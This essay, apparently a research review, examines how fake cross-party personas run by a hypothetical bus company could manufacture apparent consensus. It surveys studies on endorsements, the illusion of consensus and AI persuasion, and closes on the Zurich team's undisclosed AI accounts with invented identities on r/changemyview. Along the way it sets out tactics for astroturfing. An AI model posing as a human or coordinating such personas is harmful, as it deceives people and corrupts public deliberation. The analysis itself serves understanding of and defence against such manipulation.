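For any one newspaper, dividing the second expression by the first gives (1 − Φ(p)) / Φ(p), so a less likely endorsement should move readers further. According to Nieman Lab's *Newspaper endorsements need to surprise to influence* (2008), the economists estimated a 10% chance that The New York Times would endorse George W. Bush in 2000. In the model, that endorsement would have moved readers nine times as far as the paper's endorsement of Al Gore. They estimated a 17% chance that The Dallas Morning News would endorse Gore, so an endorsement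 of him there would have moved readers about five times as far as one of Bush.

Knight and Chiang studied newspaper endorsements using survey data on 32,014 readers. They compared the 12% who were interviewed after their paper published its endorsement with similar readers interviewed earlier. Readers moved towards the endorsed candidate, and moved further when the endorsement went against the paper's usual lean. The most biased papers had little or no influence. The Brown Daily Herald (2008) reports an effect of under 1% for unsurprising endorsements and up to 3% for surprising ones. The published version, Chiang and Knight (2011), has the same main finding.

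This is the best evidence from outside a survey experiment that unexpected support is more persuasive, and it concerns a choice that people cared about. But it isn't a randomised trial. A conservative newspaper that endorses a Democrat may be responding to a weak Republican campaign, which could also be changing its readers' minds. Comparing readers before and after publication reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

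*Breaking Through the Information Bubble* (Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent attempt to measure surprise directly, which gave less clear results. On 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election, the researchers asked Americans how likely Trump was to win. In one study, 268 people then read that the polling analyst Nate Silver's gut feeling favoured Trump. In the other, 260 read that the forecaster Allan Lichtman predicted Kamala Harris would win. The researchers attributed each report at random to The New York Times or Fox News, then asked for a new estimate.

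They measured the change as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of a person's odds after reading minus the logarithm of their odds before. Zero means no change, and a positive number means a move towards Trump. In natural logarithms, a value of 0.4 would take someone from 50% to about 60%.

| Forecast and readers | Attributed to The New York Times | Attributed to Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Trump wins, Democrats | 0.096 | 0.018 |
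| Trump wins, Republicans | 0.177 | 0.109 |
| Trump loses, Democrats | −0.218 | −0.423 |
| Trump loses, Republicans | −0.259 | −0.093 |

Bronnikov and colleagues conclude that surprise mattered more than the source's credibility. If so, people should change their estimates more when the Times favours Trump and when Fox favours Harris. Three of the four comparisons between outlets fit, but Republicans changed their estimates less when Fox favoured Harris than when the Times did. None of the four differences is statistically significant. The researchers also found that people whose first estimate was further from the forecast tended to change it more, but careless first answers would produce the same pattern. They expect surprise to wear off with repetition. If they are right, a persona can contradict its own side only a few times before readers stop being surprised.

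Other recent work suggests that a story that contradicts an outlet's politics can make the outlet's own audience more suspicious. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe at Purdue University. Participants chose a news outlet with a clear political label, then read a story about mask mandates or critical race theory that contained false claims and either fitted or contradicted the outlet's politics. Committed partisans agreed less with the stories that contradicted the outlet's politics and thought them less accurate.

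This resembles what happened in Petty and colleagues' experiment when a writer broke with his group using weak arguments. But partisans tend to choose outlets that share their views, so an unexpected story would usually also have contradicted the reader's own opinion, and that alone could explain the disagreement. Jackson and Hoewe also measured mental effort partly by asking whether the story was surprising, which makes it hard to tell surprise from careful thought.

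An outlet's opponents may react more warmly. Yamamoto and Chang (2025), in *Source-Inconsistent News From Partisan Media*, showed Democrats and Republicans headlines from CNN and Fox News. When the opposing side's outlet ran a headline that went against its usual politics, people felt more favourable towards the outlet, because the headline was both unexpected and welcome. Together, the two sets of experiments are further reason to think that progressives would respond better to Walt's endorsement than conservatives would.

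### When both parties endorse the same policy

Walt and Renee are supposed to be persuasive as a pair, so studies of joint endorsements are closer to their case. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fieldwork ran from August to November 2020, according to CU Boulder. Participants read one of two pandemic plans, attributed to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale.

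Average support was 0.66 when the plan came from the opposing side, 0.93 when it came from a coalition of both sides, 0.99 when it came from experts and 1.00 when it came from the participant's own side. The coalition differed clearly from the opposing side but not from the participant's own side (p = 0.448).

Cross-party endorsement may help for two reasons. People may reason that a policy must be good if even rivals agree on it, or they may just look for their own side's approval and find it. If the first explanation were right, a joint endorsement should beat one from a person's own party, and in this experiment it didn't. The joint endorsement drew more support overall because it avoided the loss that each party's endorsement alone causes among its opponents. The gain was small, about a quarter of a point on the scale.

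Baxter-King and colleagues also found no extra benefit from agreement between unlike people in October 2020, when they named Trump and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, as joint endorsers of the vaccine. Naming Fauci alone raised intentions to vaccinate by 5.5 points. Naming Trump alone lowered them, and naming both men left them at roughly the same level as naming no endorser. Fauci was then a largely nonpolitical figure, so this wasn't an agreement between parties.

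*Updating amidst Disagreement* found that partisans who knew their own party's position still took the other party's position into account when they could rate a policy on a continuous scale. So opponents' views may have some influence, even though Flores and colleagues couldn't detect any beyond that of approval from a person's own side.

If people mostly look for their own side's approval, the operator has less need for Walt and Renee to agree in public. Walt could speak to conservatives and Renee to progressives in separate groups, and neither audience would have to know about the other. That would be easier to arrange than a public agreement and harder for neighbours to notice. It would also make the operation more like ordinary astroturfing in two places. But parties and their leaders have an authority that Walt and Renee lack, so each audience might need to hear from many voices instead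 of one.

### From known messengers to unknown accounts

| Study | Design | Messenger | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berinsky | Survey experiment, 1,701 people | Republican senator compared with Democratic congressman | 9 points among attentive readers, not significant | At once; no significant differences a week later |
| Larsen and colleagues | Field trial, 2,032 counties | Trump on Fox News compared with no advertisement | 103 vaccinations per county, one-tailed p = 0.097 | Until a month after the campaign |
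| Baxter-King and colleagues | Survey experiment, 14,946 people | Trump compared with no endorser | 9.2-point fall in intentions | At once |
| Knight and Chiang | Before-and-after comparison, 32,014 readers | Newspapers endorsing against their lean | Up to 3%, against under 1% for expected endorsements | From publication to around election day |
| Bronnikov and colleagues | Two survey experiments, 528 people | The New York Times compared with Fox News | No significant difference | At once |
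| Flores and colleagues | Survey experiment, 12,955 people | Both sides compared with the opposing side alone | 0.27 on a seven-point scale | At once |

All the messengers in the table are politicians or outlets whose politics readers already knew or learned from the researchers. To know Walt's politics, his neighbours would have to remember a year of his posts or look them up. In Berinsky's experiment, the Republican's lead was clear only among people who had passed attention checks, even though the story named his party. In a busy discussion group, many readers would see an endorsement from someone called Walt and not realise it was surprising.

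An unknown account like Walt would also avoid some of the reactions that famous people provoke. People haven't spent years disliking him, so he probably wouldn't have the large negative effects of Trump, Biden and Obama, but he would also lack Trump's influence over his own supporters. *Who is the Party?* (2025) provides the nearest evidence on less prominent people. In this experiment, partisans saw examples of people from the opposing party. Those who saw people with unexpected views came away with milder stereotypes of that party and warmer feelings towards it than those who saw typical members. This suggests that individual examples can change how people see a whole party, but warmer feelings towards conservatives wouldn't necessarily lead people to vote for a bus tax.

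Timing is a problem for the company too. If the effect of Walt's endorsement fades as quickly as Isakson's did, an endorsement in September will do little for a vote in November. Walt could wait until the last few days, but then fewer people would have time to hear about it. A council decision would suit the company better, because the effect would need to last only until the meeting.

In Knight and Chiang's model, readers follow a surprising endorsement because they think the newspaper knows something they don't. As the newspaper's information gets worse, ρ shrinks towards zero, and even the most surprising endorsement stops influencing them. Isakson had also helped write the provision he was defending, whereas Walt has no obvious way of knowing more about bus finances than his neighbours do. The operator could invent a past job for him at the county roads department, but neighbours could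 check that as easily as they could check his car lot.

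## How agreement between opponents is read as independent evidence

A neighbour who wonders how much Walt knows about bus finances may be reassured when Renee's account reaches the same conclusion. One person can be careless or misinformed, but two people who dislike each other's politics seem unlikely to make the same mistake. Probability theory supports this reasoning as long as the two made up their minds separately, and it also shows how much less reassuring their agreement should be if they didn't.

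### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. In the model, a biased adviser can be more useful than the neutral one most people would prefer, because a recommendation that goes against the adviser's bias is so informative. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* quotes Calvert's statement that such advice could be "enough to reverse prior preferences". Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm in a proposal before it is too late.

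Suppose, for illustration, that a natural supporter of bus taxes endorses a good one with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.7, while a natural opponent endorses a good one with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.05. The strength of each endorsement as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the endorsement if the tax is good divided by its probability if the tax is bad. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, for the supporter and 0.3 / 0.05, or 6, for the opponent, so the opponent's endorsement is stronger evidence that the tax is good.

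To find out what a reader should now believe, convert the reader's starting belief into odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio and convert back. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the tax is good has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The opponent's endorsement raises the odds to 0.43 × 6, or about 2.57, and 2.57 / 3.57 is 72%. The same steps give the other results:

| Adviser | Belief if the adviser endorses the tax | Belief if the adviser doesn't |
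|---|---|---|
| Natural supporter | 36% | 13% |
| Natural opponent | 72% | 24% |

If this reader will vote for the tax only when its chance of being good passes 50%, the opponent's answer could change the vote, but neither of the supporter's possible answers would. So a sceptical reader does best to consult a fellow sceptic, and an enthusiast should consult a fellow enthusiast, whose doubts would be informative. Calvert concluded that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational person should practise "selective exposure", or listening mainly to sources on their own side, though people usually treat that habit as closed-mindedness. Here it would lead residents who doubt the tax to consult Walt.

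The result depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that a natural opponent would endorse a bad tax. If opponents did this 15% of the time, perhaps because some had private reasons for wanting the buses, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2 and the reader's belief would reach only 46%. Readers have little opportunity to learn the real rate, since they rarely see a committed opponent of taxes endorse one.

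### Adding the second endorsement

If Walt and Renee decide independently, the chance that both endorse the tax is the product of their separate chances. Independence has a precise meaning here: once we know whether the tax is good, learning what Walt did tells us nothing more about what Renee will do. With Renee as the natural supporter and Walt as the natural opponent, the steps are:

1. If the tax is good, both endorse it with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
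2. If the tax is bad, both endorse it with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035.
3. The joint likelihood ratio is 0.27 / 0.035, or about 7.7.
4. The reader's odds rise from 0.43 to 0.43 × 7.7, or about 3.3.
5. The reader's belief is now 3.3 / 4.3, or about 77%.

Walt's endorsement alone would have raised the reader's belief to 72%, so Renee's adds only five points. This helps explain why the operator had Renee complain early on that sales taxes fall hardest on the poor. If readers also see her as a natural opponent, with a different objection from Walt's and the same endorsement rates, the joint likelihood ratio is 6 × 6 = 36 and belief rises to 94%. The most persuasive pair would therefore be two people with unrelated reasons to oppose the tax, only one of whom would need to be conservative.

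The calculation shows how much weight someone should give to agreement if they reason well and know the advisers' habits. It doesn't predict how many votes the company would win, because real readers don't do these sums, and joint endorsements had only a small effect in the experiment by Flores and colleagues.

*How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 British participants. People took agreement among informants as a sign that the informants were accurate and competent, even when they knew nothing else about the question. The inference was weaker when the informants were systematically biased, which is sensible because a shared bias could produce agreement without anyone being right. If a conservative and a progressive both support a tax, they don't appear to share a bias, so their agreement seems to need another explanation, and the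 obvious one is that the tax is a good idea.

### One operator behind both voices

The bus company will have both accounts endorse the tax whether it is good or bad. The chance of a joint endorsement is therefore 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who knew the company controlled both accounts should stay at 30%. A reader who doesn't know this goes to 77%, and the entire 47-point rise comes from the false belief that two people decided separately.

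A reader may suspect common control without being sure of it. Let c be the chance, before either account endorses the tax, that one operator runs both and wants it passed. The two possibilities combine like this:

- If the tax is good, both accounts endorse it with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.27.
- If the tax is bad, both accounts endorse it with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.035.

With c at 10%, the first line gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.343 and the second gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.035 = 0.1315. The likelihood ratio is 0.343 / 0.1315, or about 2.6. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by 2.6 gives about 1.12, or a belief of 53%. With c at 50%, the two probabilities are 0.635 and 0.5175, and the ratio is about 1.23. The odds are then about 0.53, or a belief of only 34%.

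| Chance of common control | Both endorse a good tax | Both endorse a bad tax | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.035 | 7.7 | 77% |
| 1% | 0.277 | 0.045 | 6.2 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.343 | 0.132 | 2.6 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.635 | 0.518 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

A 10% suspicion of common control removes half of the effect because an honest pair like this would rarely agree. Given the reader's starting belief, an honest pair has only about an 11% chance of both endorsing the tax, whereas the operator's pair is certain to. This improbability makes their agreement evidence of common control as well as of a good tax. A reader who began with a 10% suspicion should now put the probability of common control at about 51%.

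This depends on when the reader forms the suspicion. A reader who has already taken the agreement into account and still sees only a 10% chance that one operator runs both accounts should be 72% confident. It also depends on what operators want. If the chance of common control is 10%, but only half of such operators would want this tax to pass, the relevant c is about 5% and the reader should be about 61% confident.

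Common control also differs from ordinary bias. Leaders choosing between real advisers have to weigh bias against redundancy, and *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader whose closest ally may offer only redundant information. A redundant adviser still has some connection to the facts. If Walt and Renee were real people who had both relied on one consultant's report, their agreement would be about as informative as the report. Because one operator controls both and endorses the tax regardless of the facts, their agreement is not evidence for it.

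### What suspicion costs real alliances

Suppose the town's taxpayers' association and its bus riders' union, after months of argument, really do agree that the tax is worth paying. Readers who can't tell this alliance from the company's pair of personas will treat the two alike. A reader with no suspicion that the agreement is staged rightly becomes 77% confident that the tax is worth paying. With a 10% suspicion, the same reader reaches only 53%, and with a 50% suspicion, the agreement is nearly worthless as evidence.

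At 10% suspicion, the company still gains 23 points over the starting belief, while the real alliance loses 24 points of the credit it deserves. At 50%, the company gains about four points and the alliance loses about 42. General distrust is therefore a poor defence, because distrust strong enough to make faking agreement pointless also destroys most of the value of real agreement.

*When consensus becomes cheap*, a Substack post by baronca, warns that if any wave of support could be synthetic, "genuine movements can also be dismissed as artificial". Judging by the arithmetic, this dismissal would be easy. Someone who opposes the tax doesn't need to prove that the riders' union is fake. Raising a reader's suspicion from 1% to 10% lowers the reader's confidence from 73% to 53%, and a few remarks about bots might raise suspicion that much even if no operation exists.

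The damage would be greater for people and groups that residents don't already know. Residents who have known the head of the taxpayers' association for 20 years have little reason to suspect that a bus company invented her. A new group that organises online, or a resident who posts under a nickname for fear of an employer, can't rely on that familiarity. An honest conservative with an ordinary profile who had really changed their mind would look a lot like Walt.

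Cross-party agreement is also one of the few signals a busy voter can use without studying a bus budget. If voters stop trusting it, they may rely on what their own party says, which would make cross-party majorities harder to build. This is a prediction from the model. The experiments on shared sources don't test it, because none of them gave participants reason to suspect that one hidden person was behind everyone who agreed.

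### Do people discount a shared origin?

The reader in the model adjusts perfectly for any doubt about whether sources are independent. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people discount agreement in an easier case, when they can see that several statements have one origin.

Early evidence suggested that people give agreement less weight when they know the sources worked together. Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty reported in 1987 that several speakers persuaded people more than a single speaker did with the same arguments, but lost this advantage when people learned that they had worked together as a committee. In the pair's 1981 experiment, three arguments for compulsory final exams from a single fellow student persuaded students no more than one argument did.

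In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) measured how common readers thought an opinion was. In their first study, 177 students read comments about preserving open land from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Some read one comment from one man, some read three comments from the same man, and some read the same three comments from three different men. They then estimated what percentage of homeowners in the state supported the idea. The estimates averaged 57% after a single comment, 66% after three comments from one man and 72% after three comments from three men.

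So one man who repeated himself seemed to speak for more people than one who spoke once. Most of the students correctly remembered how many people they had heard from, and the results held when the researchers looked only at those students. Repetition had this effect even when it was accidental. When 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party, those who saw two extra copies, included by mistake, estimated that 44% of the party agreed, compared with 38% among those who saw it once. Weaver and colleagues concluded that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people mistake familiarity for popularity.

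Their best-known result is that one person making the same point three times in different words had, on average, 90% of the influence of three people speaking once. That figure appears to be the ratio of the raw estimates, 66% to 72%. But a single comment already produced an estimate of 57%, so repetition added nine percentage points and the additional speakers added 15. By this measure, repetition had about 60% of the effect of additional speakers, which is still substantial.

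The effect also has a limit that matters for Walt. In another study, a party member argued for a more moderate position on abortion. When he belonged to an invented Belgian party, repetition raised the estimated share of members who agreed from 43% to 63%. When he was a Republican, repetition made no significant difference (43% and 39%), presumably because students already knew where Republicans stood. A final study, at Princeton, found that prior knowledge could protect people only briefly. Students there knew that most of their peers opposed opening law and business schools, and they initially ignored repeated comments in favour. But among those who first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article, estimates of student support on a seven-point scale were 4.37 after repeated comments and 3.55 after one.

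Most people in the town know that conservatives dislike new taxes. If Walt posts five times in favour of this one, his neighbours probably won't conclude that night that conservatives have changed their minds, but they might a week later, when they remember the opinion better than who held it. This makes it hard for the operator to choose an issue. Walt's endorsement is surprising when party positions are known, but repetition works better when nobody knows what the neighbours think, and in that case agreement between a conservative and a progressive means much less.

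### The illusion of consensus

Weaver and colleagues measured how popular an opinion seemed, while Yousif, Aboody and Keil measured whether people believed the claim itself in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, along with one pessimistic article. Another group read the same articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

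Four articles based on one expert were 13 points more convincing than one article, almost the same gain as from four articles based on four experts. If people counted only original sources, there would have been no gain from repeating one expert. The researchers then tried to remove this illusion by replacing the journalists with students who had no expertise, asking people to recall the experts before giving a rating, and asking other people beforehand which kind of agreement they would find more believable.

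| Experiment | Gain from four separate sources | Gain from one source cited four times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points | 2 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points | 1 |
| Readers recall the sources first | 14 points | 11 points | 3 |
| Readers who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 points | 14 points | 6 |
| News about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points | 19 |

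Only the last difference is statistically significant. But the six-point gap comes from comparing groups of about 40 people each, so the comparison could have missed a real tendency to discount. Only half of the people endorsed the principle that separate sources are more believable. A third said both kinds of agreement were equally believable, and the rest preferred the shared source.

When four reports of a bear all traced back to one student, people treated them as the single sighting they plainly were. An economic forecast is different, because four journalists who cite the same expert may have chosen her for being the best. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, which makes their participants' trust in the repeated forecast look more reasonable. It also suggests that people might give repeated claims less weight if they understood that nobody had chosen the source on merit.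 Judging whether a bus tax is worth the money is more like judging the economic forecast than the bear sighting.

Later results are mixed. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes Australian experiments, the first of which reproduced the illusion with articles about a fictional tax policy. In the follow-up experiments, people gave more weight to separate sources when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one attempt to replicate the study by Yousif and colleagues. It records that attempt, a student project reported by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, as a failure.

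In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had 78 Americans each judge 60 real-world claims using imitation social media posts. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus. On average, people gave slightly more weight to independent sources than to shared ones, but only 23% of participants did so consistently, so the average can make most people seem more careful about sources than they are.

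Longer exposure may help people distinguish repeated sources from independent ones. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops, citing either ten different experts or mostly the same one. After the first few posts, confidence was similar in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who kept seeing the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern. The analyses included 132 people in the first experiment and 146 in the second.

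These results probably overstate how observant ordinary readers are, because the researchers excluded participants who misremembered the sources. The researchers also tested only one topic, on which few people have strong opinions. Even so, the results give the operator a reason to stop after two or three endorsements. Readers seem to give that many similar weight whether the sources are shared or separate, while a tenth might add little or start to look like a campaign.

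Participants in all of the experiments on shared experts could see the common source, whereas the company hides it. Walt cites the cost of road widening and Renee cites families without cars, so even a reader who carefully checked where their arguments came from would find two different lines of reasoning. The experiments are relevant to partial exposure. If somebody noticed that both accounts had taken figures from the same company brochure, many neighbours might not be troubled, because different people can find the same brochure convincing. They would probably react differently to proof that one company wrote both sets of posts, which is more like learning that only one student saw the bear.

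### Changing what people say

An apparent majority can also affect people who never accept it as evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who had to judge the lengths of lines aloud often went along with a group that was obviously wrong, but did so much less when they could write their answers privately. Psychologists therefore distinguish public from private influence, as in *Attitude change*, Wood's (2000) review of research on persuasion. Someone may agree in public because others probably know better, or to avoid a quarrel. Richardson and colleagues (2025) write that people may align with a group out of "a desire for social favor, even against their better judgment".

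An interview in McKinsey's *Author Talks* describes how 10% of Twitter users produced 80% of the content and tended to hold more extreme views than the public. People who mistake this minority for the majority keep quiet, so only the minority is heard, which the interview calls a collective illusion. An operator could start one by getting a few real conservatives to think that their side now supports the tax. If they don't object, other conservatives see no objections and draw the same conclusion, and real people then maintain the false impression without the company's help.

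Richardson and colleagues suggest that adults understand these pressures and can therefore be wary of agreement that built up one person at a time, though they describe the existing evidence on such wariness as mixed. For example, a neighbour who knows that nobody likes to argue with Walt may not treat the silence after his post as strong evidence of agreement.

The difference between what people say and what they believe matters most where they speak publicly and vote privately. Residents who kept quiet in the discussion group can still vote against the tax in November, and the company will have gained nothing from their silence. A council hearing has no secret ballot to correct the impression of agreement, so if no conservative objects there, council members can't tell whether the conservatives were persuaded or just thought they were alone.

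## What AI systems achieve when they argue under a partisan identity

The messengers in the experiments so far were real people, or fictional people whose lines a researcher wrote. An AI system writes its own lines and can answer objections as they come, so it might persuade better than a fixed quotation from a senator, or it might give itself away. In one recent experiment, an AI spoke for a political party while taking positions that listeners didn't expect from that party.

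### A chatbot with a party and an opinion

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk about politics with a chatbot. Each participant picked the issue that mattered most to them, often the economy, and wrote a few sentences about it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condensed these into a single statement, which participants could correct. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it.

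The chatbot, also GPT-4.1, argued with them for up to four exchanges. The researchers set its party and its stance separately, so it could speak for the participant's own party or the other one, and agree or disagree with the participant in either case. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, the instructions named its party, and its first message opened with a line such as "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you."

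Two of the four combinations go against the expected link between party and opinion, and Walt fits either one, depending on the reader. A conservative who dislikes the bus tax sees him as someone from their own side who disagrees, while a progressive who already likes it sees him as an opponent who agrees. The table shows each chatbot's effect in points on 100-point scales, compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Differences marked "ns" aren't statistically significant.

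| Outcome | Own party, disagrees | Other party, agrees | Other party, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards own party | −2.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 (ns) |
| Warmth towards other party | 0.9 (ns) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Perceived distance from own party on the issue | 5.4 | 1.0 (ns) | 0.8 (ns) |
| Perceived distance from other party on the issue | −2.2 | −11.3 | −1.4 (ns) |
| Extremity of own opinion | −1.4 (ns) | 1.1 (ns) | −0.7 (ns) |

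Both surprising chatbots reduced polarisation. The opposing-party chatbot that agreed with people made them like the other party more and think it was closer to them, while the same-party chatbot that disagreed with them made them like their own party a little less and feel further from it.

The bottom row matters most for the bus company. It shows whether people became more or less extreme, which is only an approximate measure of whether they moved towards the chatbot. The statement summarised each participant's own view, so most people presumably began by agreeing with it, and a drop in extremity would usually mean that a disagreeing chatbot had persuaded them somewhat. An ally who disagreed lowered extremity by 1.4 points and an opponent who disagreed by 0.7. The gap is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so surprise gave the chatbot no detectable advantage in changing minds.

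Exploratory subgroup results don't support the idea either. Democrats' opinions softened by 2.6 points when a Democratic chatbot disagreed with them and by 2.3 when a Republican one did, so this small shift seems to have come from hearing disagreement, whichever party the chatbot identified with. Republicans' opinions barely moved in either case.

The attempt at persuasion wasn't strong, though. The chatbot had instructions to be brief and respectful, and it may have been too polite, because 46% of the people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them didn't report afterwards that it had mostly disagreed. Among those who did notice, the drop in extremity was slightly larger, at 1.8 points, but still not significant. Random assignment also protects that comparison less, because people who notice disagreement may differ from people who don't.

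Participants were also suspicious of the surprising partisan chatbots. They rated the predictable chatbots above the midpoint for how accurately they represented their party's views, and the surprising ones below it. The surprising chatbots also reduced participants' trust in AI more. Walt's neighbours could likewise doubt his conservatism instead of revising their opinion of the tax.

### The effect that lasted

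At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a survey that the researchers presented as unrelated. Almost all the effects had faded, and only one difference held up after correction for the number of tests. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still placed their party 3.9 points further from their own view than the comparison group did.

That exception deserves more attention than its size suggests, because it concerns what people believe their own side thinks, and engineered consensus is supposed to create false beliefs of that kind. If a conservative comes to think in September that other conservatives have softened on the bus tax, and still thinks so in October, the company has gained something even if that person's own opinion hasn't changed. The immediate effect was about as strong among Republicans (5.6 points) as among Democrats (5.2), although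 Republicans didn't become significantly cooler towards their party.

Part of this effect may come from the chatbot's claim to speak for "many" members of its party, which is a direct statement about what the party thinks. When it had to disagree, it was also instructed to correct people's tendency to overestimate how far their own party shares their views. Walt speaks only for himself, and if he claimed that many conservatives agreed with him, the real conservatives in the group could contradict him.

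Some of the added warmth may have little to do with surprise either. Even the predictable opponent, which disagreed, made people feel 2.3 points warmer towards the other party, though this effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at participants who had recognised its stance. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a similar fall in hostility after partisans talked with an AI from the other side. A civil conversation with an opponent may be pleasant enough to improve people's opinion of the other party, whatever position the opponent takes.

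It is hard to know how these results would have differed if people had thought the chatbot was human. *Synthetic Contact* cites research in which people saw AI sources as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, which made them more receptive to opposing views. A persona that passes for human would lose that advantage. But a 2025 paper by Boissin and colleagues, which Kim's team cites, found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a person. People may also care more about a real neighbour's opinion than about one plainly assigned to a chatbot.

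### What it costs to speak from the other side

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studies the reverse of Walt's situation, an AI that people believe is working for their opponents. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then spent three rounds trying to talk each participant out of one such belief.

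Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI models can have biases, in no particular direction, which their makers try to correct. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. Half of these warnings also included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

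| | No warning | Warning of bias against the participant's party, with photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Share who completely reversed their view | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The stronger warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the version without the photograph cut it by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than the general remark about bias, which means that people were reacting to the direction of the bias and not just to the word "bias". The reduction was similar whether or not the participant's own party tends to hold the mistaken belief, and strong partisans didn't react significantly more than weak ones.

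In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, but weren't noticeably more dismissive. Their resistance looks more like scrutiny than refusal to listen, and nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

If a party persona works like such a warning, Renee's case for the bus tax might be about a quarter less persuasive to conservatives, and the company could avoid that loss by having Walt make the case instead. This benefit is smaller than the one in the classic story about surprising advocates, because Walt would only avoid a loss of persuasiveness. A neighbour who never mentioned politics would avoid it too, as Wood's results also suggested. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell any group that ChatGPT was biased towards the participant's own party, so their results can't show whether an ally is more persuasive than a neutral speaker.

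The comparison has limits. A warning about skewed training data tells people directly that the speaker is biased, whereas they would have to infer bias from Renee's politics. The topics also had answers that most economists accept, and people may change their minds more readily on such questions than on whether their town should raise a tax.

### The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

In both of those experiments, people knew they were talking to an AI. But between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used AI systems with invented identities to post replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, without telling anyone. Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, even partly.

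*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes three methods of generating replies, one of which the researchers assigned at random to each new post. In the first, a language model saw only the post. In the second, it also received a profile of the poster, including gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. With every method, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it, usually within about 15 minutes.

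The team replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that their authors hadn't later deleted.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the author | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The six-to-one ratio overstates the AI's advantage because the human figure includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even with one hasty sentence. The team's comparison with regular users is fairer. The AI with a profile did better than 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and better than 98% of those with a long record of earning deltas. But more than half of the original posts are missing from the analysis, and the rates could be too high if people were more likely to delete a post when nobody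 had changed their mind.

The team adds that no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. This may mean that an operator can run a persona undetected, but users may also have had suspicions they didn't post.

### Invented lives, and an argument over consent

The accounts claimed personal backgrounds as well as making arguments. According to the forum's moderators, one claimed to be a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Like Walt, he argued for a position that readers would not expect from someone with his stated identity. Others claimed personal trauma or professional experience that an AI could not have had.

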